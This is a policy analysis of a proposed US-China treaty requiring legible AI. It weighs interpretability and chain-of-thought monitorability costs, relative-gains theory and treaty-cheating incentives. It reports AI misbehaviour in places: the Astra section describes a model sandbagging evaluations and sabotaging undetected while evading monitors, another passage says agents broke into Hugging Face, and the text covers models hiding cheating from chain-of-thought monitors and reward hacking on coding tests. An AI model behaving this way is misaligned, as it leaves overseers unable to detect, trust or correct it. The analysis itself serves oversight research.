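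But most of the evidence Roussel and colleagues give that the fear is growing comes from the leader's side. It includes open letters signed by prominent Western researchers, American opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump has since rescinded. They also cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including China, raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI but did not commit to giving up any capability.

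### The companies that asked to slow down

Some of the people building the most advanced systems became more worried in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his call for slower development on 12 September. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he pointed to early signs of AI improving itself and to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 but thought the newer systems had made the situation "totally different". He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making their systems safer. He wanted some of that time to go to interpretability research, on which much of legible AI depends.

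Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward", and linked it to his own proposal for an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

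Not everyone was persuaded. The Indian Express reports that the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors, but he wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and said that a handful of organisations must not control it. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

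Social media posts endorsing a slowdown commit their authors to little, so the companies' actions are better evidence. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks. Altman also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators desks, laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, and OpenAI promised similar access. These arrangements resemble the inspection a legibility treaty would require, although the evaluators would not work for a rival state.

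The companies' behaviour is only a rough guide to what governments would do, because a government that falls behind may fear for its country's security, while a company loses customers. Amodei gave weight to both danger and rank. He called it reckless to build AI too fast, but warned that not building it could leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he seems to believe in both a high C and a high W, and a high W makes restraint harder to sustain. The executives who backed him also run American companies or, in Hassabis's case, a laboratory owned by one. Their alarm may make the leader more willing to pause, but in the model the laggard needs more persuading.

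## How large the performance penalty is

To weigh a legibility treaty, a government has to know how large the performance penalty for legible AI is. Researchers have measured it for several designs, mostly on small models and narrow tasks. The penalty ranges from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computing power. The design that needs the most computing power could let an inspector trace parts of a system's workings connection by connection, while designs with small penalties leave the inspector much more dependent on the owner's honesty.

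### Turning computing costs into months

Suppose a legible system needs k times as much computing power as an opaque one of equal ability. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, it will reach k times its present level after t months, where:

t = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

This is how long a state would have to wait before its legible systems could do what opaque ones do today. g would be 15 if each year developers used five times as much computing power and their algorithms became three times as efficient. Both numbers are uncertain and either could fall, so the table also gives the slower rates used earlier.

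| Yearly growth in effective compute | k = 1.25 | k = 2 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.4 months | 7.6 months | 50 months | 75 months |
| 10-fold | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 15-fold | 1.0 month | 3.1 months | 20 months | 31 months |

The same tax sets a state back longer when growth is slower. At 15-fold annual growth, a state recovers from a doubling of costs in about three months, which is less than the American lead of four to eight months. At threefold annual growth, recovery takes nearly eight months, which would use up almost any lead in that range.

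The formula suits training costs best. If a legible system needs extra computing each time it runs, its owner can have it on schedule but can run fewer copies, and t is the wait until it can run as many as before. The formula also assumes k stays the same as systems grow, which is a guess for every design discussed here.

### Answers that a checker can follow

The earliest figures come from Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier experiment on school maths. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy in that experiment at 60% for the model trained to produce checkable solutions and 80% for the one trained only to get the right answer.

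A loss of accuracy has no fixed equivalent in computing power, but counting extra attempts gives a rough idea. If the 60% model made two independent attempts at every problem, and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer, it would succeed 84% of the time. This would take twice the computing power, or about three months of progress at 15-fold growth. A model that fails a hard problem once will often fail it again, so reaching 84% would probably take more computing power than this.

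Kim and Lee tried a remedy that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested, splitting the work between a solver and a translator. The solver learned only to get the right answer. The translator rewrote the solver's working in a form that a small verifier could check, and it lost reward if it changed the answer. The translator also played the sneaky role from the original experiment, where it received the correct answer so that it could avoid it.

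The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. On a test of 1,024 grade-school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct, a difference of one problem. When Kim and Lee used a method similar to the original one to train a single model to be both correct and checkable, it got only 22.3% right.

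That last figure may exaggerate the tax. The checkable model in the original experiment kept three-quarters of the accuracy of the model trained for correctness, while Kim and Lee's kept two-fifths. Kim and Lee suggest that their model may have done worse because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, so some of the loss they measured could come from skipping that step.

The 0.1-point loss for the translator needs similar caution. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and better organised during training, but did not test whether people found them easier to check. Running a second model of the same size also adds to the cost of each answer, perhaps roughly doubling it. A state could avoid most of that expense by translating only the answers an inspector asked about.

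But a rival might not accept translated answers. A good translation can show that an answer is right without making the solver that produced it any less opaque. If the owner had trained the solver to behave differently in a war, correct and well-explained answers to peacetime questions would not reveal it. The training method also depends on an answer key, which exists for school maths but not for most questions a government would ask its AI. Once the inspectors had left, the owner could also disconnect the translator and keep using the solver at full strength.

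### Networks simple enough to trace

An inspector who wants to understand the solver itself needs a different kind of network. In an ordinary, "dense" network, each unit connects to many others, and the network spreads each concept across many units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI with most of these connections fixed at zero. The sparsest kept about one connection in a thousand.

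The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. One task was to decide whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark, which depends only on how it began.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Two units near the start of the network detect a quotation mark and its type, and a later component finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

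This kind of knowledge let the researchers predict mistakes before they saw them. They found that one model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and mislead the model, and it did. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. An inspector who could predict a military system's mistakes this way would learn far more than one who could only test it from outside.

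Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and running, as dense models of comparable ability. At 15-fold growth a year, that gap equals 20 to 31 months of progress. Gao and colleagues think better training methods and software could narrow it considerably, but they doubt that sparse networks will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They consider it infeasible to build an interpretable frontier model this way.

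They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, which is tiny by current standards. The 100-to-1,000 range therefore applies to small models doing simple tasks, and using it for a frontier system is an extrapolation. Interpretation also takes labour. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour in a more capable model to be enormous, and they accept that some behaviour may have no simple description.

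Even with that performance penalty, much of the network might remain hard to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed connections one at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each connection mattered. They then checked each rule on text the language model had not seen.

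In Gao and colleagues' model, the rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero connections they sampled. The share was 9.6% in a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. Sparsity clearly helps, but most connections still failed the test, even among those that affected predictions most, where roughly a quarter passed. A reliable rule also describes only when a connection matters, not what it contributes.

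Some designs reduce performance much less but also reveal less about how the model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several. One method retrains a finished model so that each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier in the text, draws on only a few specific words. The retrained model performs nearly as well as the original. An inspector could then see where information came from, but would still have to work out what the rest of the network did with it.

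Another design makes the units in a layer compete, so that more of them respond to a single recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues report that the losing units still carry many concepts at once, at low strength, and that a later step in the network can amplify them again. If a treaty required only one part of a network to be legible, the complexity could likewise move to parts that the rule did not cover.

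Gao and colleagues also tried a compromise. They kept the dense model and trained a sparse model alongside it to help explain how it works. When they changed the sparse model's record of which type of quotation mark had opened a string, and made the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. They suggest training sparse models like this for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

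This approach would be attractive for a treaty because the state could keep its full-strength system and pay only for the companion. But the inspector would have to trust that the two models matched in the most important cases, and the state might have a strong incentive to make them differ there.

### Reasoning in plain language

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest thing to inspect, because the models produce it anyway. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model grade chains of thought from zero to four on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and on coverage (whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer).

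The Google DeepMind researchers used only hard questions that the models had answered correctly, because on an easy question a model may not need its written reasoning and may simply produce a justification. They tested five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B. Converted to percentages, the scores ranged from 97% to 99.9% for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage. So in 2025 a developer could build a leading model with readable reasoning, apparently without giving anything up.

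Readable reasoning helps an inspector only if it reveals what the model is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes tests of this built at OpenAI. In one, a model is given a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. If its program passes the checks anyway, the model must have cheated, and a second model, the monitor, looks for signs of this in the reasoning. The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 90% scores 0.81, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

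Monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they had only actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. To see whether size mattered, the team also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor, probably because a larger network can do more computation internally for each word it writes.

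OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computing power needed to replace a large model with a small one that reasons for longer. The small model uses more power per answer because it writes more. If the owner used that extra power to let the large model reason for longer instead, the large model would be slightly more capable than the small one but much less monitorable. If the swap raised a state's computing costs by 25%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the state would lose about a month of progress at 15-fold annual growth.

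The performance penalty might be larger for governments. OpenAI trained each model in the family only once and measured ability on maths, science and coding. It also left out the time users wait for an answer, which could matter a great deal in a cyberattack. A state already running its largest model at full effort would have little room to make the swap without losing ability.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used the same phrase for what a developer gives up by not training directly on the chain of thought. In moderation, rewarding models during training for keeping signs of cheating out of their chain of thought made them both more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, they kept cheating but stopped writing down that they meant to. A treaty that relied on readable reasoning would have to prohibit training directly on the chain of thought, and inspectors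 would need a way to check that nobody was doing it.

### Whose reasoning is it?

A developer could disclose a model's entire chain of thought and still be unable to prove that it reflects the computation behind the answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways to govern AI systems while they run, treats access to the chain of thought and its accuracy as separate requirements, and finds that current evidence does not establish accuracy.

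Guan and colleagues reply that perfect accuracy isn't necessary, as long as a monitor can tell from the text whether the model is misbehaving. This standard makes sense for a company overseeing its own model, because the company wants the monitor to succeed. A rival state's inspector could not assume that the model's owner wants the same. The owner might have trained the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues say their scores do not test for deliberate evasion of any kind.

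Full disclosure would also change more for some companies than for others. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI gives its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the full text. Guan and colleagues could include models from DeepSeek and Moonshot in their comparison because both companies show users the complete chain of thought. A universal disclosure rule would therefore require OpenAI to reveal what two of its Chinese competitors already show. OpenAI's models would perform no worse, but a competitor could train on the text.

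### What opaque reasoning might gain

The performance penalty for keeping reasoning readable is small only as long as nobody finds a better way to reason that isn't readable. A written word carries much less information than the internal state of the network that produced it. Some experimental models therefore skip the writing and pass their internal state directly from one step to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this limits what outsiders can see even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. It suggests studying hybrid models that keep part of their reasoning visible.

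OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has moved in this direction. Fortune (2026) reported in September that it uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before producing a word, and called the architecture more efficient. Several safety researchers told Fortune they were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

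If a treaty banned such architectures, the tax would equal the computing power they save. If looping halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability, a ban would delay progress by about three months at 15-fold annual growth. If a later design cut the requirement by a factor of ten, the delay would be about ten months, longer than the whole American lead. Both figures are hypothetical, and a negotiator would want a measured one before agreeing to anything.

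There is better evidence on how much visibility has been lost. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

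The decline also appeared in tests where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, according to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that the report calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI has published results from the same tests for several earlier models and released much of the test material, so outsiders can at least follow the trend.

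Astra also behaves better than Sol in some respects. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI can reasonably weigh this against the loss of visibility, because it is mainly worried that a model will misbehave on its own initiative. A rival state also has to worry about the model's owner, because Astra evaded monitors when people told it to, and a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would give it that instruction.

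The trend also affects which side would bear the larger penalty. If a treaty set Sol's level of monitorability as the minimum, the United States would have to give up or rebuild Astra, and would lose some or all of what it had gained since Sol. China would give up nothing if its models' reasoning is still as readable as it was in the 2025 tests. The tax would then fall only on the leader, even though the same rule applied to both countries. It could fall on China instead if Chinese developers adopted opaque designs first, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to adopt anything that saves computing power.

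OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, such as running code or browsing the web, and says this takes significant computing power. Continuously monitoring a rival's systems for an inspection would add a similar overhead to every deployment, on top of any loss of ability.

### What would a modular system cost?

A system made of separate parts might let inspectors see more than a chain of thought does, with a smaller performance penalty than a sparse network. Kim and Lee's pair of models is a very simple example. An inspector could test the solver and the translator separately and read everything that passed between them. Dividing the work barely reduced accuracy, but nearly all the problem-solving took place inside one of the two parts, where inspectors still couldn't see how it was done.

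Splitting the solver into many smaller parts would leave less hidden in each one. It would also restrict what the parts could learn by training together, which is a large part of why end-to-end systems are effective. The performance penalty would depend on where engineers drew the boundaries and how much information they allowed across them. Results from one two-part system solving school maths are not enough to estimate the penalty for a frontier model, so the months in the table should not be read as estimates for modular AI in general.

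### How the costs compare with the lead

At 15-fold annual growth, the American lead of four to eight months equals a ratio of between 2.5 and 6.1, so the United States could accept a 25% tax alone and stay well ahead.

Adopting weight-sparse networks would set the leader back by far more than its lead at any plausible growth rate in effective compute. Making up a hundredfold tax in eight months would require effective compute to grow a thousandfold a year. A leader that adopted these networks would therefore depend entirely on its rival's compliance to stay ahead.

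If both sides complied, the leader might keep its lead, but only if both lost the same share of performance. Gao and colleagues' results are mixed on which side would lose more. Among their small models, larger ones combined ability and interpretability better, which would favour the state with more chips. But they had trouble keeping bigger models interpretable, which suggests that the most capable systems might lose the most performance. The tax would then fall more heavily on the leader.

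Both signatories would also lose ground to countries and companies outside the treaty. With a hundredfold tax and 15-fold growth a year, any outsider less than 20 months behind would overtake them both. By that measure, a treaty between the United States and China that required weight-sparse networks throughout would need to include every developer within 20 months of the frontier. A treaty that required readable reasoning would set the signatories back by a month or so, and could leave most of those developers out.

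## How much a change in relative standing changes a state's security

A state that knows how many months of progress it would lose to a legibility tax still has to judge how much less safe that loss would make it. If its rival accepts the tax too, the answer depends on what the rival could do with a better relative position and on how capability turns into victory.

### When a rival's gain is a threat

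Joseph Grieco gave the pessimistic answer in 1988 in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. No higher authority protects states from one another, so a partner can turn what it gains from a deal into military strength or bargaining power and use it later. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would benefit it if its partner would benefit more. Grieco expressed a state's view of a deal in a formula. With V for its own gain, W for its partner's and r for how much it minds the gap, the deal is worth:

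V − r(W − V)

If both sides gain, the state accepts as long as its partner's gain is less than 1 + 1/r times its own. At r = 1, its partner can gain almost twice as much, and at r = 4, almost 25% more.

A legibility tax takes capability from both sides, but under the formula a laggard can still favor it without any gain in safety. Take the earlier leader with 100 units and laggard with 50. If both lose half, the leader values the tax at −50 − 25r and the laggard values it at −25 + 25r, so a laggard with r above 1 would welcome the tax purely for the damage to its rival. If both lose 20 units, each values the tax at −20, whatever r is.

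Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states could behave as Grieco predicted even if they cared only about their own welfare and not about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, each state can use force against the other. When the losses from war are low enough that attacking could be worthwhile, a state that gains more from a deal might use the gain to attack, so its partner has reason to refuse. When an attacker would lose more than it could win, the partner can let the other side gain more and be no less safe.

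Suppose two states have divided something worth 100. The laggard holds 12 of it, because it has a 12% chance of winning everything in a war. A treaty then raises that chance to 27%. Fighting is now worth 27 to the laggard minus the damage it would suffer in the war, so it can credibly threaten to fight only if that damage would be less than 15. A war between nuclear-armed states would do far more damage than most things they dispute are worth. The leader's chance of winning could therefore fall by 15 points without making it less safe, as long as its nuclear deterrent still worked.

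*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that recommends Powell's work, objects to treating the two kinds of gain as alternatives. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed their contested border. Goodwill followed, which the post calls a dividend, but the border still divided land that both countries wanted, and India got less of it than it wanted. A legibility treaty would settle the two sides' relative standing, and if it made AI safer for both, it would also produce a dividend. A state could value the added safety highly and still refuse the treaty because of where it would stand relative to its rival.

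Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that Grieco's relative-gains problem impedes cooperation when only two states matter, but finds it much less important when more do. In a larger group, a state that gains less than its partner still gains ground on states outside the deal, and if it refuses, it falls behind those that cooperate. The United States and China are so far ahead in AI that they come close to the two-state case, where Snidal and Grieco largely agree.

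### One tax, two formulas

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two kinds of contest function. The ratio form is the one used in the earlier examples. In the difference form, the leader's chance depends on its margin:

1 / (1 + exp((B − A)/d))

A is the leader's capability and B is the laggard's. The scale d sets how large a margin must be to be nearly decisive. One of Hirshleifer's curves corresponds to a d of 25. The table gives the chance that a leader with 100 units of capability prevails against a laggard with 50, using an exponent of 1 in the ratio form.

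| Tax | Ratio form | Difference form, d = 10 | Difference form, d = 25 | Difference form, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 99% | 88% | 62% |
| Both lose half | 67% | 92% | 73% | 56% |
| Both lose 20 units | 73% | 99% | 88% | 62% |

Halving both sides' capability leaves the leader's chance of winning unchanged in the ratio form, but lowers it by 15 percentage points in the difference form when d is 25. The difference form depends only on the gap in capability, which shrinks because the leader gives up 50 units and its rival gives up 25.

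The leader loses less at the other two scales, because half the original margin is still nearly decisive when d is 10, and even the full margin gave the leader little advantage when d is 100.

Whether the ratio or the difference form is right depends partly on how luck affects each side's strength. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, note that most models of conflict assume luck multiplies strength, which leads to the ratio form. They add that luck which adds to or subtracts from strength, which leads to the difference form, may be equally plausible, depending on the application. A research breakthrough that doubled whatever a laboratory could already do would multiply strength. If a tax halved both sides' strength, it would also halve the effect of the breakthrough, and the odds would stay the same. A storm that grounded a fixed number of drones would subtract from strength.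 It would do as much damage after the tax as before, so luck would have more influence on the outcome, which would hurt the side that was ahead.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit open battlefields where both sides are well informed and their weapons never lose effectiveness. The difference form fits better when the loser has somewhere to hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired or distracted. He also objected more generally that the ratio form can't account for states that live in peace or give in without a fight. Under that form, if neither side armed, the smallest force would win everything, so someone would always arm and nobody would submit.

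Under the difference form, both sides may spend nothing, or one side may spend nothing and still have some chance of winning. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, where d is 25 and each side values the prize at 100, neither side spends anything and each expects half the prize. In another, one side values the prize at 400 and spends about 66, while the other still values it at 100, spends nothing and keeps a 7% chance of winning. A laggard that can keep some security without competing has less to fear from falling further behind.

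The disagreement is partly about units. The ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithm of capability, since exp(m × ln A) equals Aᵐ. Halving both states' capability subtracts the same amount from each on a logarithmic scale, so an analyst who measured capability that way would call the tax neutral even while using the difference form. Before two delegations argue about whether a tax is fair, they need to agree on which measure of AI capability best predicts military strength, a question no source has settled.

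### Thresholds

Both formulas give smooth curves, but security may change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a state needs at least 30 units of capability to protect its power grid and hospitals from AI-assisted attacks. A proportional tax of 39% leaves the laggard just above that minimum, and a tax of 41% leaves it just below. The leader is safe either way. If the minimum were 60, the laggard would already be unsafe before the tax, and only the leader could lose this kind of security.

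This makes most sense for dangers that the treaty does not reduce. The minimum would probably fall too if the attacks came from the rival's AI and the tax weakened that AI as well, but not if they came from terrorists or a state outside the treaty. Teller's fear that the Limited Test Ban Treaty would leave the United States without a working missile defence was of this kind.

Dominance may also have a threshold. If dominance requires a lead of 40 units, the leader has it now and would keep it under a proportional tax of 19%, but lose it at 21%. If dominance requires a ratio of three to one, the leader doesn't have it, and no proportional tax will change that. But a fixed tax of 25 units on each side would reduce the leader from 100 to 75 and the laggard from 50 to 25, giving the leader dominance even though neither side had become more capable.

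In the most extreme version, the stronger side always wins, however small its margin. Hirshleifer notes that Frederick Lanchester's standard equations for combat work this way. Some political leaders talk about AI as if the same were true of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Emery-Xu and colleagues report that President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world".

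### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

People who think a lead would be decisive expect advanced AI to do most of the work in research and industry. They think its owner could run a very large number of copies, pull ahead economically and technologically, and turn that lead into military superiority. *Against racing to AGI* sums up this view by quoting a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

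He and others also worry that AI could find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make a missile defence that no missile could get through. Either would remove the main reason a state can tolerate a rival's relative gains in Powell's model, because a war against a state that could no longer retaliate might do the attacker little harm.

Even a short lead could be enough to change a state's security if progress sped up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the normal rate, the American lead of four to eight months would equal between three and seven years of ordinary progress.

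*Against racing to AGI* argues that being first to AGI may not be enough to dominate a rival. It describes AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Dominance might require level 30 against a rival's level 15, whereas people who favour a race seem to assume that at some point a lead of one level will be enough. A 15-level lead would be hard to get because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast AI can make them.

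A laggard could also steal what it could not build. The paper cites a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can withstand the most determined operations by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally reach level two or three. If theft failed, a frightened rival could sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.

Self-improving AI might still give one state a large lead before anyone could respond. The paper argues that a state that lost control of such an AI would not dominate anyone. This is a good reason to fear the race, but a leader that kept control might still dominate.

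The paper summarises the argument in a table of payoffs. Each state gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing alone would be worth 4 if the winner dominated the loser, but the paper lowers this to 3 because such dominance is doubtful. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still gets 1 rather than 0 by racing against a rival that races. Racing is therefore never worse than restraint with these payoffs, so the case for holding back depends on the paper's further claim that one state's restraint makes the other's more likely.

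An October 2026 follow-up to the July 2025 paper, written by the same pair with Matthew Rendall, says that AI coding agents arguably show the early stages of AI improving itself, which makes a rapid breakaway more plausible. But it also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

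A leader can accept a proportional tax most easily if any lead is decisive or if only an enormous one is. In the first case, the tax preserves the leader's advantage as long as the laggard complies. In the second, a state a few months ahead has no dominance to lose. A leader loses most from the tax if dominance requires a moderate margin that it already has or expects to reach soon.

A leader's security also depends on what its rival believes. Even an unfounded fear of a disarming first strike could make a state quick to use its own weapons in a crisis. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that many governments would start a war over a danger they regard as science fiction, especially against a nuclear-armed country. They think such a war would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A leader in that position might be safer with a smaller lead.

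### Rivals outside the treaty

Any state or company that does not accept the tax gains on both signatories. The earlier invented example of an outsider with 40 units showed this for the ratio form. Hirshleifer gives versions of both the ratio and difference formulas for more than two rivals, so the table below compares them.

| | Leader | Laggard | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, before the tax | 53% | 26% | 21% |
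| Ratio form, after | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Difference form (d = 25), before | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| Difference form, after | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The outsider overtakes the laggard in both versions. In the difference form, the leader's chance falls by 33 points, but the laggard's chance rises because the laggard gains more from the leader being weaker than it loses from the outsider's advantage. The two signatories could therefore disagree about how urgent it is to bring others into the treaty.

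Snidal was optimistic because a deal that strengthens its members gives them an advantage over everyone else. Here the deal weakens its members, so outsiders gain the advantage instead. Suppose each state uses Grieco's formula but compares its loss with the average loss of all the other states. With no outsiders, the halving gives the leader a relative loss of 25 units and the laggard a relative gain of 25. Adding one outsider raises the leader's relative loss to 37.5 units and eliminates the laggard's relative gain. Each further outsider makes the comparison worse for both.

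These calculations treat every outsider as an enemy. Washington would worry less about gains by Britain than by Russia, and under Powell's condition an outsider's gains are dangerous only if it might use them. A company has no army, but its government may take over or buy its systems. If the company publishes its models, the signatories can run them too. A treaty that limited only what the two states built would then do little to limit what they could use in a war.

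### What inspection would tell each side about the gap

Governments act on their estimates of relative standing, and AI capability is harder to measure than a stock of missiles or aircraft. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two states could go to war because each believes it has a good chance of winning. Inspectors who could examine a rival's systems might correct a mistaken estimate, but what they learn could also change how recklessly each side develops AI.

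In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the safety of the race depends partly on decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage in performance improves a state's odds of winning. The model uses a difference-form contest, meaning that those odds depend on the difference between the rivals' performance.

When enmity is high (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), a race in which both states' capabilities are public is less likely to end in disaster than one in which each state knows only its own, provided that decisiveness, the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner, is below about 6. Above 6, the public race is more likely to end in disaster. At 6, a state that cuts its safety level by 0.1 to gain 0.1 in performance raises its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 65%. Above that point, two states that can see they are level have a strong incentive to cut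 safety. As decisiveness falls, cutting safety gains them less, so both quickly become more careful. States that cannot see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly because they do not know whether the race is close.

The paper illustrates the pattern with four historical cases.

| What rivals knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Little | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
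| A great deal | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Inspections could have exposed the bluff. Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone a real Soviet lead, and Eisenhower responded by giving new priority to an American programme that was only four months behind.

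South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are and do not try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and one case of each kind cannot test it. The missile race also fits the model awkwardly, because the state that thought it was far behind was in fact ahead.

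Whether a gap of four to eight months in AI is small depends on decisiveness, which can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Under the model, inspections are more likely to calm a race if they start while the route to a decisive system is still unclear, and more likely to speed it up if they start once both sides can tell how far away that system is.

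Inspectors would also learn mainly about the systems a state had built under the treaty. If the leader's advantage lay in opaque designs it had agreed not to use, the two sides might appear almost equally capable, and each would have to guess how far apart they would be if the treaty collapsed.

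## How the payoff from cheating grows with the penalty

A state that secretly breaks a legibility treaty keeps the capability its rival has given up, so a heavier tax makes cheating more rewarding for both sides. The reward grows much faster for the laggard than for the leader, because the laggard can use the extra capability to overtake, while the leader is already ahead.

### What each side gains

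Let Δ be the capability gap and t the tax, both in natural logarithms of capability. On this scale a gap of 2 makes the leader about 7.4 times as capable as the laggard, and a tax of 1 divides a state's capability by about 2.7. A state that is ahead by x prevails with probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

If the state is behind, x is negative. This is the ratio form of the contest function with m = 1, rewritten for logarithms.

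When both sides obey, the tax cancels out, so the leader's chance is f(Δ) and the laggard's is f(−Δ). If only the laggard cheats, its chance rises to f(t − Δ). If only the leader cheats, its chance rises to f(Δ + t). The table uses an invented gap of 2.

| Tax (t) | Capability divided by | Laggard's chance if it cheats | Laggard's gain | Leader's chance if it cheats | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
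| 0 | 1 | 12% | – | 88% | – |
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% | 0.15 | 95% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 50% | 0.38 | 98% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 55 | 88% | 0.76 | Over 99% | 0.12 |

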